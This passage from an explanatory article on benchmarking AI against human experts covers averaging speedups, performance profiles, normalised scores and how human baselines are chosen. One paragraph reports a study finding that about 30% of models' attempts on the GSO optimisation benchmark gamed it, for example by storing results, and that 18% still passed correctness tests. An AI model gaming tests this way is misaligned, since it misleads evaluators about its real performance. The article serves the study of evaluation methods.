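|---|---|---|---|---|
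| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.61 | 1.92 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on time saved, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on geometric mean speedup. Kimi K3 is seventh of the 16 agents on time saved but third on the geometric mean. The two measures differ most in how they count very large speedups. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast adds 0.09 to a task's saving, because only a tenth of the original time was left to save. In the geometric mean, it counts as much as going from 1 to 10. Sonnet made every program at least 1.25 times as fast. Opus did so on 27 of the 32, and must have had larger speedups than Sonnet on some of those 27.

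Three of Opus's five misses occurred because its provider's safety system stopped the runs over cybersecurity or biology content. Opus saved 65.6% of the running time on the other 29 tasks, so the stops account for most of its deficit. A fair comparison would need Sonnet's average on the same 29 tasks, though. Removing the stopped runs would also raise Opus's geometric mean to about 4.5.

Opus's published lead on that measure, 3.94 to 3.83, is small and would have disappeared if its program had run 2.5 times as slowly on just one of the 32 tasks. Neither model is clearly better by this measure, but a user who wants to reduce total computing time has better reason to choose Sonnet.

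### When one number is enough

Many people who use these results need a single number. A buyer has to choose one system, a forecaster needs one value per date to draw a trend, and a procurement contract may need a pass mark. Smith began from the view that people would use single numbers despite any objections, so researchers should find the best one. Ma and colleagues add that a ratio to expert performance can still show progress after agents solve nearly every task, when the percentage of tasks solved can barely rise.

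The main objection to a single number is that it hides how the tasks were weighted. Smith noticed that if someone describes a computer's performance as "10 seconds", listeners ask which program took 10 seconds, but they are less likely to ask this about a rate. Similarly, readers are more likely to ask which tasks were measured if they see "8.6 hours for work that takes an expert 11" than if they see "1.28 times as fast".

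The wrong average can also lead to a bad purchase. Nematallah compared results for more than 9,000 computers and found that the arithmetic and harmonic means usually agreed. But in one pair, the first machine had a slightly higher arithmetic mean while the second had a 19% higher harmonic mean, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on the average used.

The harmonic mean can exaggerate improvement over time. If an agent matches the expert on 99 tasks and is at the floor on one, matching the expert on that task too raises its harmonic mean from 0.091 to 1, an elevenfold increase. The geometric mean would rise only from 0.933 to 1.

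A single number is sound when its weights match a real workload. Two clients with different numbers of tasks like those in the invented example would get the following results.

| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks like task 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20, 10, 5 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 and 10 |
| Expert's time (hours) | 64 | 47 |
| AI system's time (hours) | 23 | 62.6 |
| AI system's speedup | 2.78 | 0.75 |

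The AI system is nearly three times as fast as the expert for client A and slower than the expert for client B, and both figures are correct. A client can get the weights from records of past work, which should include the kinds of task on which the AI system fails. For example, client A might also have two tasks like task 5, with the expert taking over each after the AI system has spent 8 hours on it. The expert alone would then need 74 hours for all the work, and the AI system with the expert's help would need 49, so the speedup would fall from 2.78 to 1.51.

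The workload should also include every stage of the job. OpenAI announced that AI models could do GDPval's professional tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts. But according to Lijo, the GDPval paper gives a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 for GPT-5 once an expert has reviewed each result and redone the ones that fail. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6, even if the model's work were instant and perfect. The figure of 100 is the speedup on one stage. The weighted harmonic mean also counts the stages that take as long as before, which can keep the overall speedup small.

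If the AI system is faster than the human experts on every task, it will be faster in total for any mix of tasks, so the weights affect only the size of its lead.

A weaker condition is that one solver's performance profile is at least as high as the other's at every τ. If each solver's performance ratios are then sorted from smallest to largest, every ratio for the first solver is no larger than the ratio in the same position for the other. Each of the three means of these ratios, and the geometric mean speedup, will therefore favour the first solver or show a tie.

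This doesn't extend to total time. Suppose solver A takes 0.1 hours on a short task and 200 hours on a long one, while solver B takes 1 hour and 100 hours. A's ratios are 1 and 2, and B's are 10 and 1, so A's profile is never below B's. But A takes 200.1 hours in total and B takes 101. The harmonic mean of A's speedups over B is 0.95, which also favours B.

Cumulative profiles are the curves to compare for a claim about hours. If both solvers finish every task, each task counts once, and A's cumulative profile is never below B's, then A's total time can't be longer than B's. In the invented example, the AI system's and the expert's curves cross in both kinds of profile, so a single number has to be based on a particular client's workload.

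## Should AI be compared with the best performer or with a fixed expert?

Adding a new AI system to a comparison can make an older one appear to overtake a human expert, even though neither one's times have changed. A standard performance profile divides each solver's time on a task by the best time of any solver on that task, so a new solver that beats the best time changes the other solvers' ratios.

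### How a new solver reorders the others

Gould and Scott came across the problem when they timed solvers on 207 least-squares problems, which involve fitting a model to data as closely as possible. In a profile of three solvers, ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems, although it failed on 22 of them and the other two failed on only 5 each. The solver diag was the fastest on 34%, and mi35 was the fastest on the fewest. The curve for mi35 was also the lowest at every τ from 1 to 5, so mi35 looked like the worst solver. But when Gould and Scott removed ma97 and redrew the graph, mi35 was ahead of diag at every τ from 1 to 10.

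They reproduced the effect with invented times for three solvers on five problems.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Time of solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Time of solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The heights of the curves for B and C depend on whether A takes part.

| | Solver B | Solver C | Ahead |
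|---|---|---|---|
| With A, τ = 1 | 0% | 20% | C |
| With A, τ = 2 | 40% | 60% | C |
| Without A, τ = 1 | 60% | 40% | B |
| Without A, τ = 2 | 100% | 60% | B |

Suppose B is an expert, C is an older AI system and A is a new one. Before the new system's release, the expert is ahead of the older system at both values of τ. Afterwards, the older system is ahead at both, and the expert doesn't regain the lead until τ = 4. The older system's times haven't changed, but someone who compared the two graphs could conclude that it had improved.

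The expert is four times as fast as the older system on problems 4 and 5, but both take more than twice the best time, which the new system set. At τ = 2, the expert's two largest wins over the older system therefore no longer count. The older system's win on problem 3 still counts, because the older system takes exactly twice as long as the new system on that problem.

Gould and Scott suggest drawing a series of profiles, leaving out the leader each time until only two solvers remain. When they did this with a larger group of solvers, removing ma97 showed that mi35 was the runner-up, and later graphs showed that rif ranked higher than it had first appeared. A benchmark with 16 solvers would need 15 graphs, and readers couldn't compare the heights of curves in different graphs because the best times change from one graph to the next. If the curves cross, researchers also have to choose a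 range of τ to decide which solver is leading.

A reversal may be a sign that the test set contains many similar problems. But Gould and Scott also saw reversals where they could find no group of similar problems, so a more varied set of tasks wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

### Measuring every AI system against the same expert

An expert-relative profile avoids the problem by dividing by the expert's time instead of the best time:

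q = (AI system's time on the task) / (expert's time on the task)

E(τ) = (number of tasks with q ≤ τ) / n

An AI system can be faster than the expert, so τ can now be less than 1. If the system fails a task, its ratio is still infinite. If the expert fails a task that the system solves, there is no expert time to divide by, so testers can set q to 0. The task then counts in the system's favour at every τ.

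With a fixed expert, an AI system's curve doesn't depend on which other systems take part, because each ratio uses only that system's time and the expert's. In Gould and Scott's example, with B as the expert, the older system's ratios are 0.67, 1.67, 0.5, 4 and 4, so it is at least as fast as the expert on 40% of the problems, both before and after the new system's release.

This holds only if testers choose the tasks without looking at the results. *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (Battista and Ralphs, 2026) uses the same kind of curve, called a "baseline profile", to compare versions of a solver with one fixed version. Battista and Ralphs leave out problems that no version solved within an hour and problems that every version solved in under 5 seconds. If a new version solves a problem that no earlier version could solve within an hour, that problem joins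 the test set and lowers the curves of all the versions that failed it.

In the running five-task example, the ratios of the AI system's time to the expert's are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 on four tasks, and the system fails the fifth. Its curve rises by 0.2 at each of these ratios and levels off at 0.8. The expert's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at τ = 1, because the expert's ratio is 1 on every task.

```
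Share of tasks
1.0 |                                EEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE
0.8 |                                     AAAAAAAAAAAA
0.6 |                        AAAAAAAAAAAAA
0.4 |                AAAAAAAA
0.2 |     AAAAAAAAAAA
0.0 |BBBBBEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE
    |+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+
    1/16    1/8     1/4     1/2      1       2       4
       Multiple of the expert's time (doubling scale)

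A = AI system   E = expert   B = both at the same height
```

The AI system needs at most a quarter of the expert's time on 40% of the tasks, at most half on 60%, and at most twice the expert's time on 80%. In the standard profile, the system's three wins all have a ratio of 1, so only the expert's curve shows how large they are. In this profile, the system's own curve shows both how often it wins and by how much.

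Suppose a second AI system joins the comparison and finishes every task in three minutes. The first system's height at τ = 10 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the standard profile, but its expert-relative profile stays the same.

Comparing with the best performer is still right for a buyer who can choose any of the systems, because a system that beats the expert may be much slower than another. Researchers who develop new methods often want this comparison too. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) compares learning algorithms with the best result that any of them achieved on each of 58 Atari video games and 50 control tasks. But a fixed expert is better for tracking progress, because a 2025 model's score shouldn't fall when a company releases a better model in 2026.

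The choice of comparison can greatly affect how impressive a system looks. *ForgeKernel* (2026) presents an AI system that writes GPU kernels and reports an average speedup of 5.54× over one benchmark's fixed baseline. Its kernels were 1.6% faster on average in a separate comparison with the best public submission for each of several operations.

### The same curve in AI benchmarks

Several AI benchmarks use a form of expert-relative profile under another name. GSO, the software-optimisation benchmark from Shetty and colleagues, has 102 tasks in which an expert has already made part of a program faster. Its measure, Opt_p, is the share of tasks on which an agent's version works correctly and runs at least p times as fast as the expert's. An agent whose program takes twice as long as the expert's has half the speed, so

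Opt_p = E(1/p)

The main GSO score uses p = 0.95, which means the agent's program may take up to about 5% longer than the expert's. At p = 0, any correct program counts, however slow. Shetty and colleagues plot the curve only up to p = 1, so it doesn't show by how much agents beat the expert.

When GSO appeared in 2025, no model reached 5% on the main score. The leader, Claude 4.0, produced a correct program on 70% of the tasks, compared with 45% for o4-mini. Claude's main weakness was therefore the speed of its programs. The two models were 25 percentage points apart on correctness (p = 0) but less than 5 points apart on the main score (p = 0.95), so they looked nearly equal on the main score alone.

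Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, as GSO (2025) reported late that year. In the latest results on Shetty and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44.1%, and GPT-5.5 has 40.2%. These results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score is probably higher.

The low end of the Opt_p curve can overstate what agents can do. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare agents' programs with the experts' and judge whether the agents had gamed the benchmark, for example by storing results instead of speeding up the calculation. On average, 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark, and 18% did so and still passed the correctness tests. The share fell as the required speed rose, because most of these tricks didn't match the expert's speedup. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate score that penalises such attempts.

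KernelBench has a similar curve, but its reference is existing software. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, asked AI models to write faster code for 250 machine-learning workloads. Their measure is

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks)

where the speedup is relative to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 2025 the best of seven models, DeepSeek R1, was faster than PyTorch on just under 20% of the tasks. By 2026, agents were close to the maximum at p = 1. In *EGG* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 beat PyTorch on 99% of the 100 medium-difficulty tasks. At that level, only a higher p can show further progress, as Ouyang and colleagues had expected.

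Dividing by a fixed reference can also reduce the effect of the test computer, since a faster machine speeds up both the AI's program and the reference program. Shetty and colleagues found that speedups varied greatly between machines but Opt_p scores stayed about the same. KernelBench scores were less stable. Kernels by DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of the medium-difficulty tasks on one graphics chip and 47% on another.

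Sometimes a company reports only one point on the curve. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can learn to act in unfamiliar environments and compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model was more efficient than the baseline on 96% of levels. That figure is the curve's height at τ = 1. The whole curve would show whether the model typically needed slightly fewer actions than people or only a tenth as many.

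### When the reference is weak

A slow expert makes every AI system look better. If the expert in the running example took twice as long on each task, the AI system's ratios would halve to 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.75. It would then beat the expert on 80% of the tasks instead of 60%, without being any faster.

KernelBench results show how much this can matter. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with PyTorch in its default mode and with torch.compile, a tool that speeds up PyTorch programs automatically.

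| System | Correct | Faster than default PyTorch | Faster than torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 87.6% | 69.6% |

With a fixed reference, other entrants can't change the order of two AI systems, but the choice of reference still can. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro when the reference is default PyTorch, but behind it when the reference is torch.compile. Comparing the two systems directly is a better way to find out which is faster.

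The reference that is stronger overall may be weaker on some tasks. In the original KernelBench tests, DeepSeek R1 beat default PyTorch on 12% of the simplest tasks but beat torch.compile on 38% of them, because torch.compile sometimes adds a delay that matters in very short programs. Testers could compare the AI with the faster of the two on each task. Dai and colleagues similarly trained their agent by giving the highest reward only to kernels more than 5% faster than both.

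Neither reference is an expert who worked on the task. PyTorch contains excellent expert-written code for single operations, but Ouyang and colleagues note that many of their tasks have no human-written kernel of their own. When a task combines several operations, PyTorch's default mode typically runs them one after another. *EGG*'s 99% therefore shows that AI can beat a general-purpose library on such tasks, which is easier than beating a specialist who has spent a week on each one.

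A strong reference isn't enough if the test covers only part of the job. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger reference, comparing five agents' kernels with those in software that companies use to run AI models. The agents still achieved speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on separate kernels. But in complete AI models, the speedup was at most 1.25 times, and only 20% of the sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. The agents' ranking also changed. Claude Code did at least as well as an agent called KDA on separate kernels, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models.

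In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) use a reference that no new software can change. For each of 235 kernel problems, they calculate the shortest time the chip could need, based on the number of operations, the amount of data and the chip's maximum speeds. A program scores 0.5 if it matches a fixed software baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. The score shows how much room for improvement remains. A speedup doesn't show this, because a program that is twice as fast as the baseline may be close to the limit on one problem and far from it on another. This approach is of little use for most professional work, though, because nobody can calculate the shortest possible time for a task such as drafting a contract.

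### Scores that shouldn't be divided

The ratios so far have compared times or speeds. Dividing one time by another makes sense because zero hours means no time at all, so a 4-hour task takes twice as long as a 2-hour one. Test scores often lack a meaningful zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average. If an expert scores 85% and an AI system scores 55%, the ratio of their scores is 0.65, but the system is only halfway between guessing and the expert.

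Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio depends on the expert's score. An AI system can score at most 1.05 times as high as an expert who gets 95%, but up to five times as high as the physicians who got 20% on the medical cases in the first section. Comparing errors instead of correct answers gives a different ratio. A system that scores 98% when the expert scores 96% is only 1.02 times as accurate but makes half as many errors.

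Marks from a scoring guide, or rubric, have no natural zero, so the ratio between two marks depends on the scale. If graders use a scale from 1 to 5 and give the expert's draft a 4 and the AI system's a 2, the expert's mark is twice as high. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same drafts would get 3 and 1, and the expert's mark would be three times as high.

One solution is to use two reference points, as researchers have long done with Atari games, where one game may award a few points and another many thousands. They set random play at 0 and an average human at 1:

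normalised score = (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score does not depend on the units or starting point of the scale. If every raw score x becomes ax + b, subtracting the scores removes b, and dividing the differences removes a. For the two drafts, testers could use a worthless draft as the lower reference, which would score 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. The AI system's normalised score is then 1/3 on both scales.

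Rescaling can't make unequal steps equal, though. An improvement from 3 to 4 may take far more skill than one from 1 to 2. Ranks are even harder to use, because they give only the order, and second place may be very close to first or far behind. Testers can count the tasks on which the AI system ranks at least as high as the expert, but this gives only the height of the curve at τ = 1. The same is true when judges say only which of two pieces of work they prefer.

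*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) turned normalised Atari scores into a kind of performance profile. For each τ, the curve shows the share of runs with a normalised score above τ. At τ = 1, this is the share of runs that beat the average human. Higher scores are better, so the curve falls from left to right. The paper recommended these profiles partly because a few unusual games can dominate the mean, while the median doesn't change even if an algorithm scores zero on almost half the games. For a single number, it recommended the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the runs.

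Later Atari results show how much the choice of average can matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports that a new algorithm had a mean normalised score of 31.33 over 56 games, but a median of 4.09 and an interquartile mean of 4.98. These figures imply that the top quarter of runs accounted for at least 88% of the total score. The choice of average also changed which of two versions of an older algorithm, IMPALA, ranked higher, since one had a higher mean (18.01 to 16.55) but a lower interquartile mean (2.69 to 3.17).

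Normalised scores can become very large when the human result is close to the lower reference point. Suppose that random play earns 10 points in a game, an average human earns 12 and an AI system earns 50. The system's normalised score is 20. If the human had earned 60 points, it would be 0.8. The score of 20 mostly reflects how little the human improved on random play. Scores can also be very high because a game suits AI. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for AI and would inflate an ordinary mean.

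In a profile of normalised scores, one inflated result stretches the curve to the right but changes its height by at most 1/n, where n is the number of tasks and each counts once. Capping every score at 1 also limits the effect of such results, and *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for one of its measures. But a cap also hides any advantage over people, so it is unsuitable for tasks where AI is already ahead.

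Testers can also base the two reference points on how much good results normally vary. *FastKernels* had to compare correctness across AI models that produce text, speech, images or robot movements. For each model, Oliaro and colleagues ran the reference software twice and measured how much the two outputs differed. A new program gets full marks if its output is about as close to the reference as the second run's was. It gets no marks if its output is at least half as far from the reference as an unrelated output, and partial marks in between. Halving or doubling these limits didn't change the ranking of the agents. For professional work, two experts could do the same task independently, and an AI system would get full marks if its result differed from one expert's by no more than the other expert's did.

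## Who counts as the expert?

An expert-relative profile compares every AI system with the same expert, but researchers must choose that expert. In the invented example, the expert has so far been one person, who solves all five tasks. Suppose a second expert attempts the same tasks under the same 8-hour limit.

| Task | AI system (hours) | First expert (hours) | Second expert (hours) | Faster expert (hours) |
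|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Failure | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Failure | 5 | Failure | 5 |
| Solved share | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The AI system solves 80% of the tasks, the same as the two experts' average. It solves more than the second expert (60%), but fewer than the experts do if researchers count the better result on each task (100%). Whether the AI beats, matches or falls short of the experts therefore depends on which comparison researchers use.

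### Five kinds of human baseline

A typical expert ranks in the middle of their profession, so about half of their peers would do better. This is the right comparison for an employer who would otherwise hire someone ordinary. The average of several experts' scores is often close to the typical expert's score, but in a small group one very weak or very strong person can change the average a lot.

Researchers can instead take the best attempt on each task, whoever made it. This shows what the group could achieve if each task went to the person who would do it best.

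Researchers can score a panel of experts by its majority vote, or count a question as solved if any member gets it right. Suppose three experts each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is right on 89.6% of the questions, and at least one expert is right on 99.2%. A real panel can always take a vote, but it can reach 99.2% only if it can tell which member is right.

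The last kind is a published expert solution, as in the software benchmarks GSO and SWE-fficiency. Its author chose the problem and could spend weeks on it. The benchmark's makers picked changes that had worked, so the expert solves 100% of the tasks by design, and nobody knows how many other experts tried and gave up. Such a solution is a good standard for the finished program, but it doesn't show how fast or reliable experts are.

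### The best human on each task

In the example, the first expert needs 16 hours and the second can't finish every task. Taking the faster expert's time on each task gives a total of 14.8 hours. A client could get that result only by knowing in advance which expert would be faster on each task, or by paying both to start every task and stop when one succeeds, which would use 29.6 hours of labour.

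This composite expert also gets stronger as researchers recruit more people. The best of n randomly chosen experts outranks, on average, a share n / (n + 1) of the profession, which is 67% for two experts, 75% for three and 91% for ten. Benchmarks that use the best attempt can therefore set quite different standards if they recruit different numbers of experts.

The composite's solved share rises too. If each of n experts has an independent probability p of solving a task, the probability that at least one solves it is

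1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten experts who each solve half of the tasks would together solve 99.9% of them if their results were independent. In practice they solve fewer, because experts tend to solve the same tasks. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of mathematicians and outstanding students had 4.5 hours for 23 difficult problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. If the teams' results had been independent, that second figure would have been 81%.

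OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 22% of the same problems in one attempt. It beat the average team but not the eight teams combined. Epoch AI points out that the combined score gives people several attempts at each problem, while the model had only one. But the average team's score probably understates what well-matched experts could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these problems at 20 to 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

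Pooling inflates AI results in the same way. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 contest on an earlier set of grid puzzles. The best single program solved 20% of the puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program.

The formula for repeated attempts in the section on time limits gives the size of the bias. If an AI system and the experts are equally good, one AI attempt beats the best of three experts a quarter of the time, and the best of six AI attempts beats a single expert six times in seven. Researchers can avoid the bias by using the same number of attempts on each side, or by comparing averages with averages.

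### ARC-AGI-2's human score

The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the grid-puzzle benchmark from the first section, has listed a human score of 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's official page, this means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, so a puzzle could count towards the 100% even if most of them failed it. Typical testers probably solved only about half of the puzzles the leaderboard uses to rank AI systems.

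The lower figure comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which used a chart in the technical report to estimate that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 leaderboard tasks. Dividing that by nine gives 53%, and by ten gives 48%.

The technical report by Chollet and colleagues never mentions 53%. It contains several higher averages, which cover different sets of tasks.

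| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by task, after the final selection |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test puzzles, after the final selection |
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts, including those on tasks later dropped |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average for the 120 leaderboard tasks |

Epoch AI gives another average, 60%. The post attributes the 75% to the public training set, which is easier and so much larger that it dominates the average. This is plausible, because Chollet and colleagues put tasks that most people solved easily into that set. The 53% estimate is therefore the most relevant to the leaderboard, but also the least certain. According to the technical report, between two and ten people tried each task. If fewer than nine typically tried the leaderboard tasks, the true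 average is higher than 53%.

By February 2026, an AI system had scored 84.6%, which is above every average in the table but below the 100%. Whether AI had passed "human level" on this benchmark therefore depended on which human score a reader chose.

The listed human scores also made ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, although the designers had made the newer one harder. ARC-AGI-2 was listed at 100% and ARC-AGI-1 at 98%, a score that came from one person who had attempted all 100 tasks. Internet workers averaged 64% on a public set of the older puzzles, but 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

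Requiring two people to solve each task doesn't guarantee that it is reasonable for most people. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed. Some very hard tasks will therefore pass by luck when researchers test many candidate tasks.

Selecting tasks that people solve can also raise the human average. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks that AI models may still get wrong, four people attempted each of 315 candidates and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, and the average on the final 136 tasks was 90.8%. That rule guaranteed an average of at least 75%. A new group of people would give a fairer baseline for the final tasks.

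ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the scoring of the benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games, has changed. The baseline for each level used to be the second-fewest moves any player needed, and is now the median player's number of moves. One reason for the change was that luck affected the results. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution however well the person played afterwards.

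ARC Prize still describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. In its published results for 25 of them, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Both figures are correct, but only the 42% figure describes a typical player.

### TasteVal's 24 experts

*TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of research planning described in the first section, compared the best human attempt on each task with each model's average over six runs. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and whose experience matched their task. An average of three experts attempted each task, with the same budgets as the models.

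The table shows the four models that used computing more efficiently than the baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Efficiency is how many times as much computing the experts needed to reach the same score. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the best expert's result.

| Model | Efficiency with computing | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
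| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead on both measures. Its lead is more impressive because comparing the best human attempt with an average AI run favours the humans.

The efficiency calculation makes the composite even stronger. For each score on a task, it uses the least computing that any expert needed to reach that score, so the baseline can switch from one person to another partway through a task. The confidence intervals for efficiency account for differences between tasks and between AI runs, but they treat the experts' results as fixed, so they don't show how much the results might change with a different group of 24 experts.

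### What reports on human baselines leave out

Few human baselines are documented in enough detail for this kind of analysis. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. They turned their criteria into a checklist for future studies. According to Romero and colleagues, common faults include using small samples of whoever was easiest to recruit, giving people and models different questions, and not reporting uncertainty.

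Similarly, Kang and colleagues audited image-question benchmarks and found that more than half of the reports that included a human evaluation didn't state how many people took part.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has three items on human baselines. Each has a minimum requirement and lists further details needed for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
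|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Results | Suitable summary scores | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of scores, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How researchers motivated participants, and the time they actually spent |

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report without a human baseline should explain why it lacks one and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only the quality of reporting, so a study with three poorly motivated participants could earn full credit by describing them accurately.

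### Educated adults or specialists?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with educated adults in general. For each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, an AI system's result would be the percentage of a representative sample of these adults that it outperforms. The researchers set a minimum level of education because many practical situations require knowledge people gain through formal education.

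Reporting a percentage avoids the composite expert because it ranks the system among real people. The proposal treats the 99th percentile as a very high level of performance. It also considers requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure.

Romero and colleagues would go further and use the world's population as the reference. They object that AI researchers often compare models with students, colleagues or online workers and then make claims about humans in general.

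A representative sample is of little use for specialist work, though. If one adult in 1,000 can do a job, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including nobody who can. An AI system could then outperform everyone in the sample and still be worse than every specialist. For chemical and biological risks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore describes experts as the most informative comparison in many cases.

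The right group of people to compare AI with depends on the claim. Someone who says that AI has reached human-level reasoning needs a broad sample of people. A hospital that wants to know whether AI can replace a radiologist needs working radiologists, preferably typical ones. A safety team that wants to know whether AI could help a novice do an expert's work needs results from both novices and experts.

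### Matching, paying and equipping the experts

Recruiting qualified people doesn't ensure a strong baseline. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on three laboratory-related tasks that also required programming. The biologists needed a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. The results of 9 to 13 biologists counted on each task. Their mean scores were only 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

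Some of the experts' errors were in biology and others in programming, so a biologist and a programmer might do better working together, as they might in a laboratory. The tasks allowed up to five hours, and the experts used about that long on average, so many may have run out of time. Liu and colleagues also excluded two incomplete human submissions, which would have lowered the experts' scores further if counted as failures.

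Pay affects how hard people try. The biologists received $200 for each task they finished, or about $40 an hour, with no reported bonus for quality. The experts in *TasteVal* earned an average of $119 an hour, and Jaffe and Sherburn also paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started.

A bonus for each solved task can also reward people for skipping hard ones. Testers of ARC-AGI-2 received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so the average scores may understate what people could do if they worked on each task for as long as they needed.

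Tools and test conditions can matter even more. The published human accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, people with unlimited time reached only 60.6%, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. These participants saw the images at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see. Whether a model that scores 80% is better than humans therefore depends on which baseline is used.

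People may also need practice with the test itself. In *TasteVal*, experts and models described their experiments to an AI assistant that wrote the code. An automatic check rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per expert run, mostly because the descriptions were too vague, compared with 0.5 per run of Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used none of the computing budget, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed. A practice task would still have made the comparison fairer.

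Researchers must also decide how much AI help the experts may use. In *TasteVal*, an AI assistant did the coding for both sides, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which suits a study of research judgement. Liu and colleagues banned AI help altogether for *ABC-Bench*, and checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing the experts' submissions with AI answers. An unaided expert is the right baseline for measuring what AI adds to human ability, but an employer whose staff already use AI should compare a new system with those staff using their usual tools.

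## Can unlike tasks be placed on one human scale?

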